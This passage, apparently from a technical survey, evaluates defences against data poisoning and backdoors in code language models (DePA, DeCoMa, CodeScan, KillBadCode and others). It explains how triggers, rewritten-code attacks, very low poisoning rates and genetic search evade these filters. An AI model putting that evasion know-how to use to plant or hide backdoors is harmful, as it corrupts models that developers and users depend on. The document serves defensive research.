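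Some poisoning has no particular target output for a defender to look for. The method in *Train in Vain* protects a dataset from unauthorised use by making it less useful for training. It inserts harmless statements into 10% of the programs, and these statements run, so they aren't dead code.

### DePA: scoring whole lines

Even in a dataset without labels, a program may contain a line that doesn't belong. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents DePA, a method designed to find dead code in datasets that pair a task description with a program. Like ONION, DePA deletes part of a sample and measures perplexity again, but it deletes a whole line at a time. It can therefore remove a dead statement without breaking the remaining code, whereas ONION's deletions leave broken code behind.

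Let $q_j$ be the perplexity of the description and program after DePA deletes line $j$. In a program with $n$ lines, the score for line $i$ is the average perplexity over all the versions that still contain it:

$$L_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} q_j$$

DePA flags line $i$ if $L_i$ is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the program's average line score. It treats the whole program as poisoned if it flags any line.

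The formula looks complicated, but it has a simple meaning. The sum of all the $q_j$ is the same for every line, so $L_i$ is high exactly when $q_i$ is low. The test is therefore equivalent to

$$q_i < \bar{q} - 1.5\,s_q$$

where $\bar{q}$ and $s_q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $q_j$. In other words, DePA flags a line if deleting it makes the rest of the sample unusually predictable. (The published pseudocode also squares each line score, which moves the cut-off slightly.)

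Suppose a six-line program contains the dead line `while random() > 68: print("warning")`. In this invented example, deleting the dead line gives a perplexity of 3.9, and deleting each of the other lines gives 5.0, 5.1, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. The mean is 4.93 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the cut-off is about 4.2. Only deleting the dead line gives a perplexity below the cut-off.

Tsai and colleagues inserted dead code into 5% of the programs in four Python benchmarks. They compared DePA with ONION, running ONION with two language models. The table gives averages, and the first two rows use ONION's better tokenizer.

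| Measure | DePA | ONION with CodeGPT | ONION with CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for finding poisoned programs | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy in locating the dead code | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Programs per minute | 88 | 54 | 3.7 |

DePA beats ONION on every measure, but its F1 of 0.28 is still low. A filter that flagged every program would score about 0.09 at this poisoning rate, and ONION with CodeGPT did no better. If DePA found all the poisoned programs, it must also have flagged about 27% of the clean ones to get an F1 of 0.28, or fewer clean ones if it missed some poisoned programs.

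The F1 results cover only MBPP and HumanEval, whose programs average eight or nine lines. HumanEval has 164 programs, so only about eight of them were poisoned. Longer programs should produce more false positives, because they have more lines that DePA could wrongly flag. If line scores were independent and normally distributed, DePA would flag at least one line in 43% of clean programs with eight lines and in 85% of those with 27 lines, the average length in APPS.

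The cut-off also matters more than Tsai and colleagues suggest. They describe a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations as comparable to the best setting they tried, but F1 rose to 0.45 at 1.9. That gain is larger than DePA's advantage over ONION with CodeLlama.

DePA is better at showing a reviewer where to look. Averaged over the four kinds of dead code, its accuracy in locating the inserted lines was 0.94 on MBPP and 0.98 on HumanEval, but fell to 0.82 on MathQA-Python (maths problems) and 0.75 on APPS (longer competition problems). Vulture and Pylint, two ordinary tools for finding unused or unreachable code, identified none of the dead code in the same kind of test. Neither detects that a condition such as `random() > 68` can never be true.

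DePA loses its speed advantage on long programs. It handled 149 MBPP programs per minute but 5.5 APPS programs per minute, compared with 14 APPS programs per minute for ONION with CodeGPT. A program with three times as many lines needs three times as many runs of the language model, and each run processes more text.

An attacker can also choose dead code that DePA is less likely to flag. Tsai and colleagues searched for such code with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes the best candidates and keeps the ones that work. The code it found lowered DePA's F1 to 0.19. DePA also depends on how programmers lay out their code, because a line isn't always one statement. C++ allows several statements on one line, and a long Python statement can cover several lines.

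### DeCoMa: finding suspicious pairs

*DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different problem. The owner of a code dataset may want to prove that somebody trained a model on it without permission. To do this, the owner can plant a watermark, a pair of harmless patterns that rarely occur together. For example, in some samples, the owner can write null checks as `null != x` and empty-list checks as `x.size() == 0`. A model trained on the data learns to produce the second pattern after the first, and the owner can test for this.

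A watermark works much like a backdoor, with the first pattern as the trigger and the second as the target output. But a watermark's target is harmless, and the owner only needs the model to show a statistically clear tendency to produce it, while an attacker usually wants a backdoor's target to appear reliably. In the paper, someone runs DeCoMa to remove the owner's watermark and use the dataset without being caught, but a defender can use the same method to look for poisoned samples.

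DeCoMa handles the missing labels by treating every element of the answer as a possible target:

1. Parse each program with tree-sitter.
2. Split names into words, so that `isEmpty` becomes `is` and `Empty`. This captures the natural-language part of the code.
3. Replace the details of each expression with placeholders. This captures its structure. For example, `boolean isEmpty = list.isEmpty();` becomes `boolean __identifier__ = __subexpression__;`.
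4. Count how many samples contain each pair of elements. In code summarization, one element comes from the code and the other from the comment. In code completion, both come from the code.
5. Flag a pair if its count is more than three standard deviations above the average for each of its two elements.
6. Find the unusual pairs in about 2,000 clean samples and remove them from the list. In Python, for instance, `numpy` and `np` often occur together for innocent reasons.
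7. Delete every sample that contains a pair still on the list.

Suppose the pair `null != __identifier__` and `__identifier__.size() == 0` occurs in 900 samples. The first element occurs with other elements in 300 samples on average, with a standard deviation of 100. For the second, the average is 400 and the standard deviation is 120. (These numbers are also invented.) The two scores are

$$\frac{900-300}{100} = 6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{900-400}{120} \approx 4.2$$

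Both are above 3, so DeCoMa flags the pair. The variables may have different names in every sample, so without the placeholders, the 900 occurrences would look like hundreds of unrelated expressions.

In its main tests, DeCoMa found every watermarked sample. It also had 100% recall on two real backdoor attacks, BadCode and AFRAIDOOR, even though AFRAIDOOR uses a different trigger in each sample. AFRAIDOOR's fixed target sentence probably helped, since all its poisoned samples share those words. These attacks poisoned 6.2% and 5% of the data, far more than the 1% in most of the earlier tests.

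DeCoMa wrongly flagged between 32% and 43% of the clean samples, compared with at most about 14% for DetBadCode in the tests on its three hardest attacks. If 1% of the data were poisoned and the false positive rate were 35%, fewer than 3% of the deleted samples would be poisoned. DeCoMa flagged about as many samples when the dataset had no watermark, so finding suspicious pairs doesn't show that anyone has tampered with the data.

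Xiao and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because CodeT5 performed almost as well after training on the remaining samples. The loss may be acceptable for a large dataset with many similar functions, but it is harder to accept for a small dataset or one that took experts hundreds of hours to label.

Recall also falls when the pair is rare. When one CodeMark watermark was in about 0.3% of the samples, DeCoMa found 84% of the watermarked samples, and at about 0.1% it found 62%. Removing those samples was enough to defeat the watermark, but a backdoor may survive on the poisoned samples that remain.

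DeCoMa also has a minimum count. When it calculates the averages, it leaves out pairs that occur in less than 0.04% of the samples, so a pair below that limit is always below average and can't be flagged. In a dataset of 450,000 samples, the limit is 180. If an attacker poisons 100 samples with a pair that doesn't occur elsewhere, DeCoMa will remove only those that happen to contain another, flagged pair.

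### CodeScan: searching a model's output

DePA and DeCoMa don't check whether code is dangerous. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, which does check this, but it examines a trained model instead of its dataset. CodeScan needs only the model's output, not the training data or the model's internal values.

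The method relies on a habit that BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models, also uses. Once a poisoned model has written the first token of the attacker's code, it tends to write the rest, even without the trigger. CodeScan therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. For one kind of vulnerability, it works as follows:

1. Take 20 unfinished pieces of code that a clean model would complete safely.
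2. Add the same token to the end of each one, and let the model write up to 60 more tokens.
3. Convert the results into syntax trees, remove superficial differences, and group results with the same structure, one line at a time.
4. If one or two structures are common enough, reconstruct the typical code for each.
5. Ask another language model, GPT-5 mini, whether that code contains the vulnerability. If it does, classify the model as poisoned. Otherwise, try the next token.

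Step 3 is called AST normalisation. Here are two ways a poisoned model might write the insecure web page from earlier:

```
with open("unsubscribe.html") as f:
    return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render()
```

```
with open('order.html') as page:
    return jinja2.Template( page.read() ).render()
```

The file names, variable names, quotation marks and spacing differ. Parsing removes the differences in quotation marks and spacing. If `VAL` then replaces each literal value and `VAR` replaces each local variable, both snippets give this simplified tree:

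```
with statement
├── open file
│   ├── call: open
│   │   └── VAL
│   └── name: VAR
└── body
    └── return
        └── call: render
            └── call: jinja2.Template
                └── call: read
                    └── VAR
```

A scanner that compares tokens, such as BAIT, may treat these snippets as different and miss the pattern, whereas CodeScan groups them together.

Normalisation can remove the detail that makes code unsafe. In Python, `requests.get(url, verify=False)` turns off a security check that `verify=True` leaves on, but the two calls have the same tree if a placeholder replaces the value. CodeScan therefore returns to the original snippets in step 4 and chooses the most common version of each argument. If most of the snippets contain `verify=False`, the reconstructed code will too.

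CodeScan also needs a rule for when a structure is common enough. It accepts the largest group if it has more than five results and is at least twice as large as the next. If there is no clear winner, CodeScan measures how evenly the results are spread using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of results in group $i$. With groups of 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the largest is three times the size of the second, so CodeScan keeps it. With groups of 7, 6, 4 and 3, no group dominates. The entropy is 1.93, or 96% of the maximum for four groups. This is above the 85% limit, so CodeScan stops following those results. If the entropy had been below the limit, CodeScan would have kept the two largest groups.

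### How accurate CodeScan is

Yan and colleagues report testing 108 models in the earlier version of their paper and 117 in the later one. Both versions include 84 poisoned models with about 7 billion parameters and six larger poisoned models. The earlier version also includes 18 clean models, and the false positive rates in the later version correspond to 27 clean models.

The table shows the later results for the 7-billion-parameter models, with counts calculated from the published rates. "Language model alone" means that GPT-5 mini examined all the output without the grouping step.

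| Method | Correct vulnerability found (of 84 poisoned models) | Clean models flagged (of 27) | Average time on poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 | 58 minutes |
| Language model alone | 77 | 3 | 176 minutes |
| BAIT | 8 | 19 | 272 minutes |
| BAIT, then a language model | 18 | 0 | 319 minutes |

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, but for three of them it flagged the wrong code. It also detected all six larger models, which had 14 to 34 billion parameters.

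The language model alone did almost as well as CodeScan, so most of CodeScan's accuracy seems to come from the language model's judgement. Normalising the trees mainly saves time and money, because the language model has much less code to read. In one comparison on models that turn off certificate checks, a scan cost about 2 cents on average with CodeScan and $2.68 with the language model alone.

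CodeScan's false positive rate of 7.4% depends partly on a manual exception. One of the three vulnerabilities is code that accepts network connections from anywhere. Clean models often write this code as `s.bind("", 0)` because it is common in tutorials, so Yan and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to ignore that pattern. Without the exception, CodeScan would probably have flagged more clean models. A defender who scans for other vulnerabilities may need similar exceptions.

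The language model can also make mistakes when an attacker disguises the code. Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to disguise the web-page vulnerability, and GPT-5 mini then identified the wrong flaw. CodeScan still recovered the code when they supplied its first token, but a person had to recognise that it was dangerous. In another test, they trained one model to produce three versions of the same vulnerability. CodeScan found two but missed the third, which the model rarely produced even with the trigger.

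CodeScan doesn't identify the poisoned samples. A defender who has the training data could normalise its syntax trees and search them for the code CodeScan recovers, but Yan and colleagues didn't test this. The search would also find clean samples in which a programmer made the same mistake. Deleting those might be worthwhile too, since the model would learn to write the same insecure code from them.

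### The cost of a billion lines

These test datasets are tiny compared with the corpora used to train large code models. The table gives estimates for a hypothetical corpus of one billion lines, divided into 50 million functions of 20 lines each, assuming that running time grows in proportion to the amount of code and that the defender uses the same hardware as in each published test.

| Method | Published speed | Estimated time for one billion lines |
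|---|---|---|
| KillBadCode with a 4-gram model | 251,820 functions in 43 minutes | 6 days |
| DetBadCode | 251,820 functions in 55 minutes | 8 days |
| KillBadCode with Code Llama | 21,854 functions in 21 hours | 5.6 years |
| DeCoMa | 450,000 samples in 17 to 39 minutes | 1 to 3 days |
| DePA | 147 to 1,250 lines per minute | 1.5 to 13 years |

Deleting one token at a time can be practical with a small model. With a 4-gram model, each deletion affects at most the next three predictions. For a 200-token function, an efficient program therefore has to recalculate roughly 600 predictions, compared with roughly 40,000 if it recalculated the whole function after every deletion. With Code Llama, however, one deletion can change every later prediction.

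A defender can also divide the work among many machines. With 100 machines, even DePA's upper estimate falls to about seven weeks. DeCoMa is harder to divide because it has to combine the counts for every pair, and the number of different pairs grows with the corpus.

Many functions don't compile on their own. If they all did, compiling the corpus at one second per function would take 579 days on one processor core, or a manageable 14 hours on 1,000 cores. Recompiling each function 200 times, with a different token deleted each time, would take about four months on the same 1,000 cores. DetBadCode avoids most of this work because it tests only candidate tokens.

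Finding the trigger is probably a bigger problem than computing time. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned samples to 50 million functions, the poisoning rate is 0.0005%, and the trigger would have little chance of reaching KillBadCode's top ten. DeCoMa would also miss it, because its minimum count would rise to 20,000 samples.

A defender could search each project or source separately, so that a cluster of poisoned samples would stand out. But each search would produce its own list of suspicious tokens, and even a 1% false positive rate would remove 500,000 clean functions from the whole corpus. An attacker could also spread the samples over many projects.

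Nobody has shown that these trigger searches work at the scale of a real training corpus. Sun et al. and Yuan et al. tested their filters on at most about 252,000 samples. DeCoMa's largest test used about 450,000, and DePA's used 21,495 short programs. Fujii et al. ran a syntax filter on 41 million Python samples, which is much closer to the size of a real corpus, but that filter can't detect a trigger with valid syntax.

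CodeScan's running time depends on the model and the number of tokens it tries, not on the size of the corpus. But it can only start after the model is trained. If it finds a backdoor in a model that took months to train, the developer still has to find the poisoned samples and train again, or try to repair the model.

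## Which poisoned samples do these checks miss?

A filter can also miss poison in a small dataset if the poison isn't the kind the filter was designed to detect. KillBadCode and DetBadCode look for unusual tokens added to an otherwise complete program. These and other defences usually did worse when researchers tested them on patterns that look ordinary, replace existing code or arise without an attacker. In some tests, they flagged clean samples more often than poisoned ones.

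### Triggers that look ordinary

Yuan and colleagues tested KillBadCode on two attacks that fit the trigger to the surrounding code. They adapted the first, MixUp, from an attack on ordinary text. The second, BadCode-PPL, is a variation on BadCode (Mixed). The "missed" columns give the estimated number of poisoned samples that remain if 1% of each dataset is poisoned.

| Task | MixUp: recall | FPR | Missed | BadCode-PPL: recall | FPR | Missed |
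|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 95.67% | 9.15% | 9 | 96.55% | 12.23% | 8 |
| Clone detection | 100% | 5.32% | 0 | 93.64% | 7.45% | 57 |
| Code search | 94.06% | 5.99% | 150 | 94.31% | 6.32% | 143 |
| Code repair | 96.19% | 1.12% | 18 | 95.23% | 2.17% | 22 |
| **Mean** | **96.48%** | **5.40%** | | **94.93%** | **7.05%** | |

Yuan and colleagues describe this as strong robustness, and KillBadCode finds nearly all the poisoned samples. But they don't report the attack success rate (ASR) after filtering, so we don't know whether the remaining samples could still implant a backdoor. About 150 samples could be enough to implant one in code search. On a different task, Wang and colleagues implanted a working backdoor in CodeT5 with 20 poisoned samples in 300,000.

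KillBadCode also wrongly flags more clean samples when the triggers are more natural. Its mean false positive rate (FPR) was 5.0% for BadCode (Mixed) and 7.05% for BadCode-PPL, although in clone detection the rate was lower for BadCode-PPL. Yuan and colleagues expect recall to drop further against attackers whose triggers match the surrounding code more closely.

Snippets that a language model writes for each sample were harder to separate from clean code. Yuan and colleagues tested DetBadCode on them in defect detection, where it had 94.22% recall and an FPR of 23.52%. That recall is a large improvement on CodeDetector, which found only 40.8% of the samples with this kind of trigger in Li and colleagues' tests. But at a 1% poisoning rate, DetBadCode would delete about 5,090 clean functions and still leave about 13 poisoned ones. The two extra stages, which had sharply reduced the FPR for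 dead code, reduced it much less here, probably because the snippets contain words that also appear in clean functions.

The reported ASR for the same test is 97.66%. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether they trained that model before or after filtering. The table's caption suggests that they used the unfiltered data, in which case the figure only shows that the attack works. If they used the filtered data, the few poisoned samples that remained were enough to preserve the backdoor.

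An attacker could also choose a token that is common everywhere. Yuan and colleagues reply that such tokens make weak triggers, and they compare `get` with `rb` in code search:

| Trigger | Perplexity | Average position in search results |
|---|---|---|
| `get` | 2.49 | 52.14% |
| `rb` | 3.34 | 4.71% |

The `rb` trigger moved code into the top 5% of results, while `get` left it near the middle, about where a model trained on clean data would put it. The token `get` appears in 61.48% of the Python functions in the dataset, alongside many different queries, so the model is unlikely to learn to associate it with the attacker's query.

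This comparison is convincing for `get`, but it leaves out tokens of intermediate frequency and triggers made of several tokens. Dead code can consist entirely of common tokens and still be a reliable trigger because the combination is rare.

### Triggers that replace existing code

Programmers can write the same step in different ways. For example, `i++` and `i += 1` both add one to `i`. A model can learn to treat one way of writing a step as a trigger, even though using it doesn't change what the program does or add a statement.

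In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four defences against triggers of this kind: activation clustering, spectral signatures, BadActs (which looks for abnormal activity inside the model) and DAN (which measures how far a sample's internal vectors are from those of clean samples). The table shows their results with 10% of the data poisoned. The column for added triggers is an average over three older attacks.

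| Model | Defence | Recall, added triggers | Recall, rewritten code | FPR, rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Activation clustering | 61% | 16% | 23% |
| | Spectral signatures | 64% | 19% | 4% |
| | BadActs | 51% | 17% | 4% |
| | DAN | 68% | 21% | 4% |
| StarCoder | Activation clustering | 92% | 48% | 26% |
| | Spectral signatures | 34% | 30% | 3% |
| | BadActs | 54% | 2% | 5% |
| | DAN | 52% | 3% | 5% |

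On average, recall for rewritten code was 18% on CodeT5 and 21% on StarCoder, about 40 percentage points lower than for added triggers. BadActs and DAN did worse than chance on StarCoder, as did activation clustering on CodeT5. (The paper's abstract says that detection rates were over 25.13% lower, but its results section gives 25.13% as an upper limit on the average detection rate itself.)

Ye and colleagues didn't test KillBadCode, DetBadCode or CodeDetector, but KillBadCode and DetBadCode would probably have trouble with these samples. Both search for tokens whose removal makes the code more natural, but the code needs every token in a rewritten step. Deleting `+=` from `i += 1`, for instance, leaves `i 1`, which doesn't parse. Even if the search flagged `+=`, the removability check would classify it as essential and keep the sample.

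Yuan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They write that DetBadCode may be less effective against changes in coding style or program-wide refactoring, and they call this an open problem.

People also had trouble with rewritten code. Ye and colleagues asked two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds to pick out poisoned samples by majority vote. The groups found 92% and 100% of the samples with dead code, but only 42% and 50% of those with rewritten code. More than half of the samples they flagged in the rewritten set were clean. The paper gives the share of poisoned samples as both 10 in 50 and a quarter, but the published percentages fit 12 in 50.

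### Does normalising the code help?

If the trigger is a coding style, the defender could convert all the training code to one standard style. Ye and colleagues tried this with CodeBERT, using a single trigger style and a 5% poisoning rate.

| Style applied to the training code | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.09% | 62.06% |
| Another way of writing the same construct | 7.15% | 63.45% |
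| A style for an unrelated construct | 88.95% | 62.01% |
| The trigger's own style | 99.23% | 61.75% |

Normalisation worked very well when it replaced the trigger's style but had no effect when it changed something else, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to normalise every construct that has more than one form. When a trigger combined two styles, removing one lowered the average attack success rate by 1 to 69 percentage points, so removing only part of a trigger may not be enough.

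The higher ASR in the last row of the table is puzzling. If every training sample has the trigger's style, that style no longer separates poisoned samples from clean ones, and the model should stop relying on it. Ye and colleagues attribute the higher ASR to the extra copies of the trigger, but a second experiment is needed before concluding that a badly chosen standard style strengthens a backdoor.

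A language model can normalise many constructs at once. Ye and colleagues had ten models rewrite 100 poisoned samples for each attack. On average, this disrupted 97% of added triggers and 63% of triggers made by rewriting code. The rate for the latter ranged from 48% with a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 77% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The paper's text describes the Qwen model as the most effective, although it had the lowest rate. All ten models are well behind today's best, which might do better.

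At the average rate, about 80 of the 219 poisoned functions in Devign would keep a working trigger. The other 139 would no longer have one, but their labels would still be false. Rewriting also takes more computation than review, because the language model has to write out every sample as well as read it. A mistake in rewriting can also damage clean code.

Counting coding styles may be more practical than removing them. Ye and colleagues suggest measuring how common each style normally is, looking for unusual departures, and checking who submitted the code. A filter could then apply token-label analysis to whole constructs. A sentence-structure test by He and colleagues did something similar for text, but it also flagged many clean samples.

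### Triggers that nobody planted

Filters are meant to delete samples that an attacker altered, but the natural backdoors that Chen and colleagues studied come from clean data. Recall is undefined here because there are no poisoned samples to find, and every sample a filter deletes is clean.

To test the filters anyway, Chen and colleagues used EliBadCode to search normally trained models for names that changed the models' answers. They then filtered the data, trained new models on it and tried the same names on them. The table shows the effect of KillBadCode.

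| Task | Measure | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | ASR | 37.7% → 43.6% | 6.4% → 4.3% | 68.1% → 62.5% |
| Code search | Average position | 27.2% → 33.6% | 28.1% → 33.2% | 26.5% → 34.2% |
| Code summarization | ASR | 8.3% → 9.0% | 16.0% → 9.4% | 3.0% → 7.8% |
| Code repair | ASR | 5.9% → 2.8% | 3.1% → 2.3% | 2.3% → 2.0% |

In code search, a higher number means a weaker trigger. KillBadCode weakened the triggers in nine of the twelve cases, but most of the changes were small, and the strongest trigger in the table still worked more than 60% of the time. Activation clustering lowered that trigger's attack success rate (ASR) further, from 68.1% to 28.7%. But it nearly doubled the ASR for CodeT5 in defect detection and raised it for all three models in code summarization.

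These results may overstate how well both filters work, because Chen and colleagues tested only the natural triggers they had found in the old model. A new model trained on different data can have different ones.

Deleting every sample that contains a suspicious word is a poor remedy. In one example, changing the variable name `path` to `filename` moved a function with a hard-coded secret key from sixth to second place for the query "Read credentials from file". But `filename` occurs in 9,218 of the Python training functions (3.66%), mostly for good reasons, and deleting them all would remove many of the best examples of code that handles files.

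Label skew doesn't reliably identify natural triggers either. When Chen and colleagues used the five most skewed tokens as triggers, the tokens worked only slightly better than random ones. Skewed tokens seem to matter mainly in combination with others. Removing `filename` from a longer natural trigger moved the triggered code from an average position of 31% to 41%. Removing the trigger's other tokens generally had a smaller effect.

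Clustering has trouble separating samples with natural triggers from the rest because these triggers move a sample's vector less than planted ones do. In CodeBERT's last layer, a natural trigger moved the vector by an average distance of 2.82, compared with 7.82 for a planted trigger.

Repairing the finished model worked much better. After Chen and colleagues trained the defect detectors to stop responding to the triggers their search had found, the average attack success rate was 3.0%. The repair needs a list of triggers, so it does nothing about any that the search missed.

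### Useless code that looks useful

DetBadCode's removability check helps against unnecessary code only if the trigger search flags the sample first. *Train in Vain* provides a hard test of such a search with FunPoison, its method of protecting a dataset by adding harmless statements.

FunPoison has no trigger, so it doesn't create a backdoor. But its statements compile and don't change the program's results, so they are hard to distinguish from a programmer's own code. *Train in Vain* acknowledges that the method could also damage training that the dataset's owner doesn't object to.

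The table shows how four filters performed with 10% of the samples poisoned. The counts are the published rates applied to 100,000 Java functions, the size of the study's dataset.

| Filter | Recall | FPR | Poisoned functions left | Clean functions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 6% | 8,300 | 5,400 |
| Activation clustering | 72% | 42% | 2,800 | 37,800 |
| KillBadCode | 41% | 24% | 5,900 | 21,600 |
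| DeCoMa | 54% | 43% | 4,600 | 38,700 |

KillBadCode found fewer than half of the altered functions, compared with all or nearly all of the poisoned samples in its own tests. It also deleted so much clean code that the share of altered functions fell only from 10% to 7.9%. Activation clustering had the highest recall, but at a 1% poisoning rate this fell to 13%, about the same as its false positive rate of 14%.

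The samples that survived filtering still harmed model performance. Before any fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model solved 31% of a set of Java programming problems on its first attempt. Fine-tuning on clean data raised this to 38%, while using data with 10% FunPoison samples lowered it to 20%. Models fine-tuned on data filtered by KillBadCode or DeCoMa still performed worse than the model before fine-tuning.

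DetBadCode would probably do no better than KillBadCode on this data. Its extra stages can't recover anything the search missed, so its recall can't be higher than 41%.

Ordinary programming tools didn't detect or remove the added statements. The researchers ran 33 CodeQL rules, including all of its Java rules for redundant and dead code, on 984 programs before and after adding the statements. Only one rule, which looks for unhandled number-conversion errors, produced alerts, and it flagged 4.3% of the programs in both versions. The formatter clang-format changes only spacing and layout, so it left the added statements in place. Models trained on the formatted data still did worse than the original model.

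Language models also failed to clean the code. In a test on 500 altered samples, Code Llama succeeded on 7% and GPT-4 on 6%. Both models date from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models could do. *Train in Vain* presents its results as evidence that removal is impractical with the methods tested, but does not claim to prove that it is impossible.

### Comments and known rules

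DetBadCode looks for triggers in code, and Yuan and colleagues say it isn't suitable for finding them in comments. The program checks wouldn't help much there, because deleting a comment almost never breaks a program, so every word in it would seem removable. In defect detection, a defender could strip all comments before training, which would disable the trigger but leave the false label. That doesn't work for code search or summarization, where half of each sample is text describing the code. For this text, Yuan and colleagues suggest borrowing defences from research on ordinary text.

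The DetBadCode paper also concedes that an attacker who knows the method's rules could design a trigger to get past them. The rules for deciding when a token is removable are handwritten, and a mistake in them can make the filter keep a poisoned sample that the search had correctly flagged. The perfect recall in tests of the extra stages doesn't rule this out, because the attacks tested are all older than DetBadCode, and MixUp and BadCode-PPL target the naturalness search, not the rules.

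KillBadCode doesn't have this weakness, because it deletes every sample that contains a flagged token. A defender who suspects a well-informed attacker could therefore skip the extra stages and accept losing more clean code. This wouldn't help if the trigger search failed, for example because the clean reference code contained the trigger. Yuan and colleagues hope to replace the handwritten rules with ones learned from data, and to combine filtering with defences that act during and after training.
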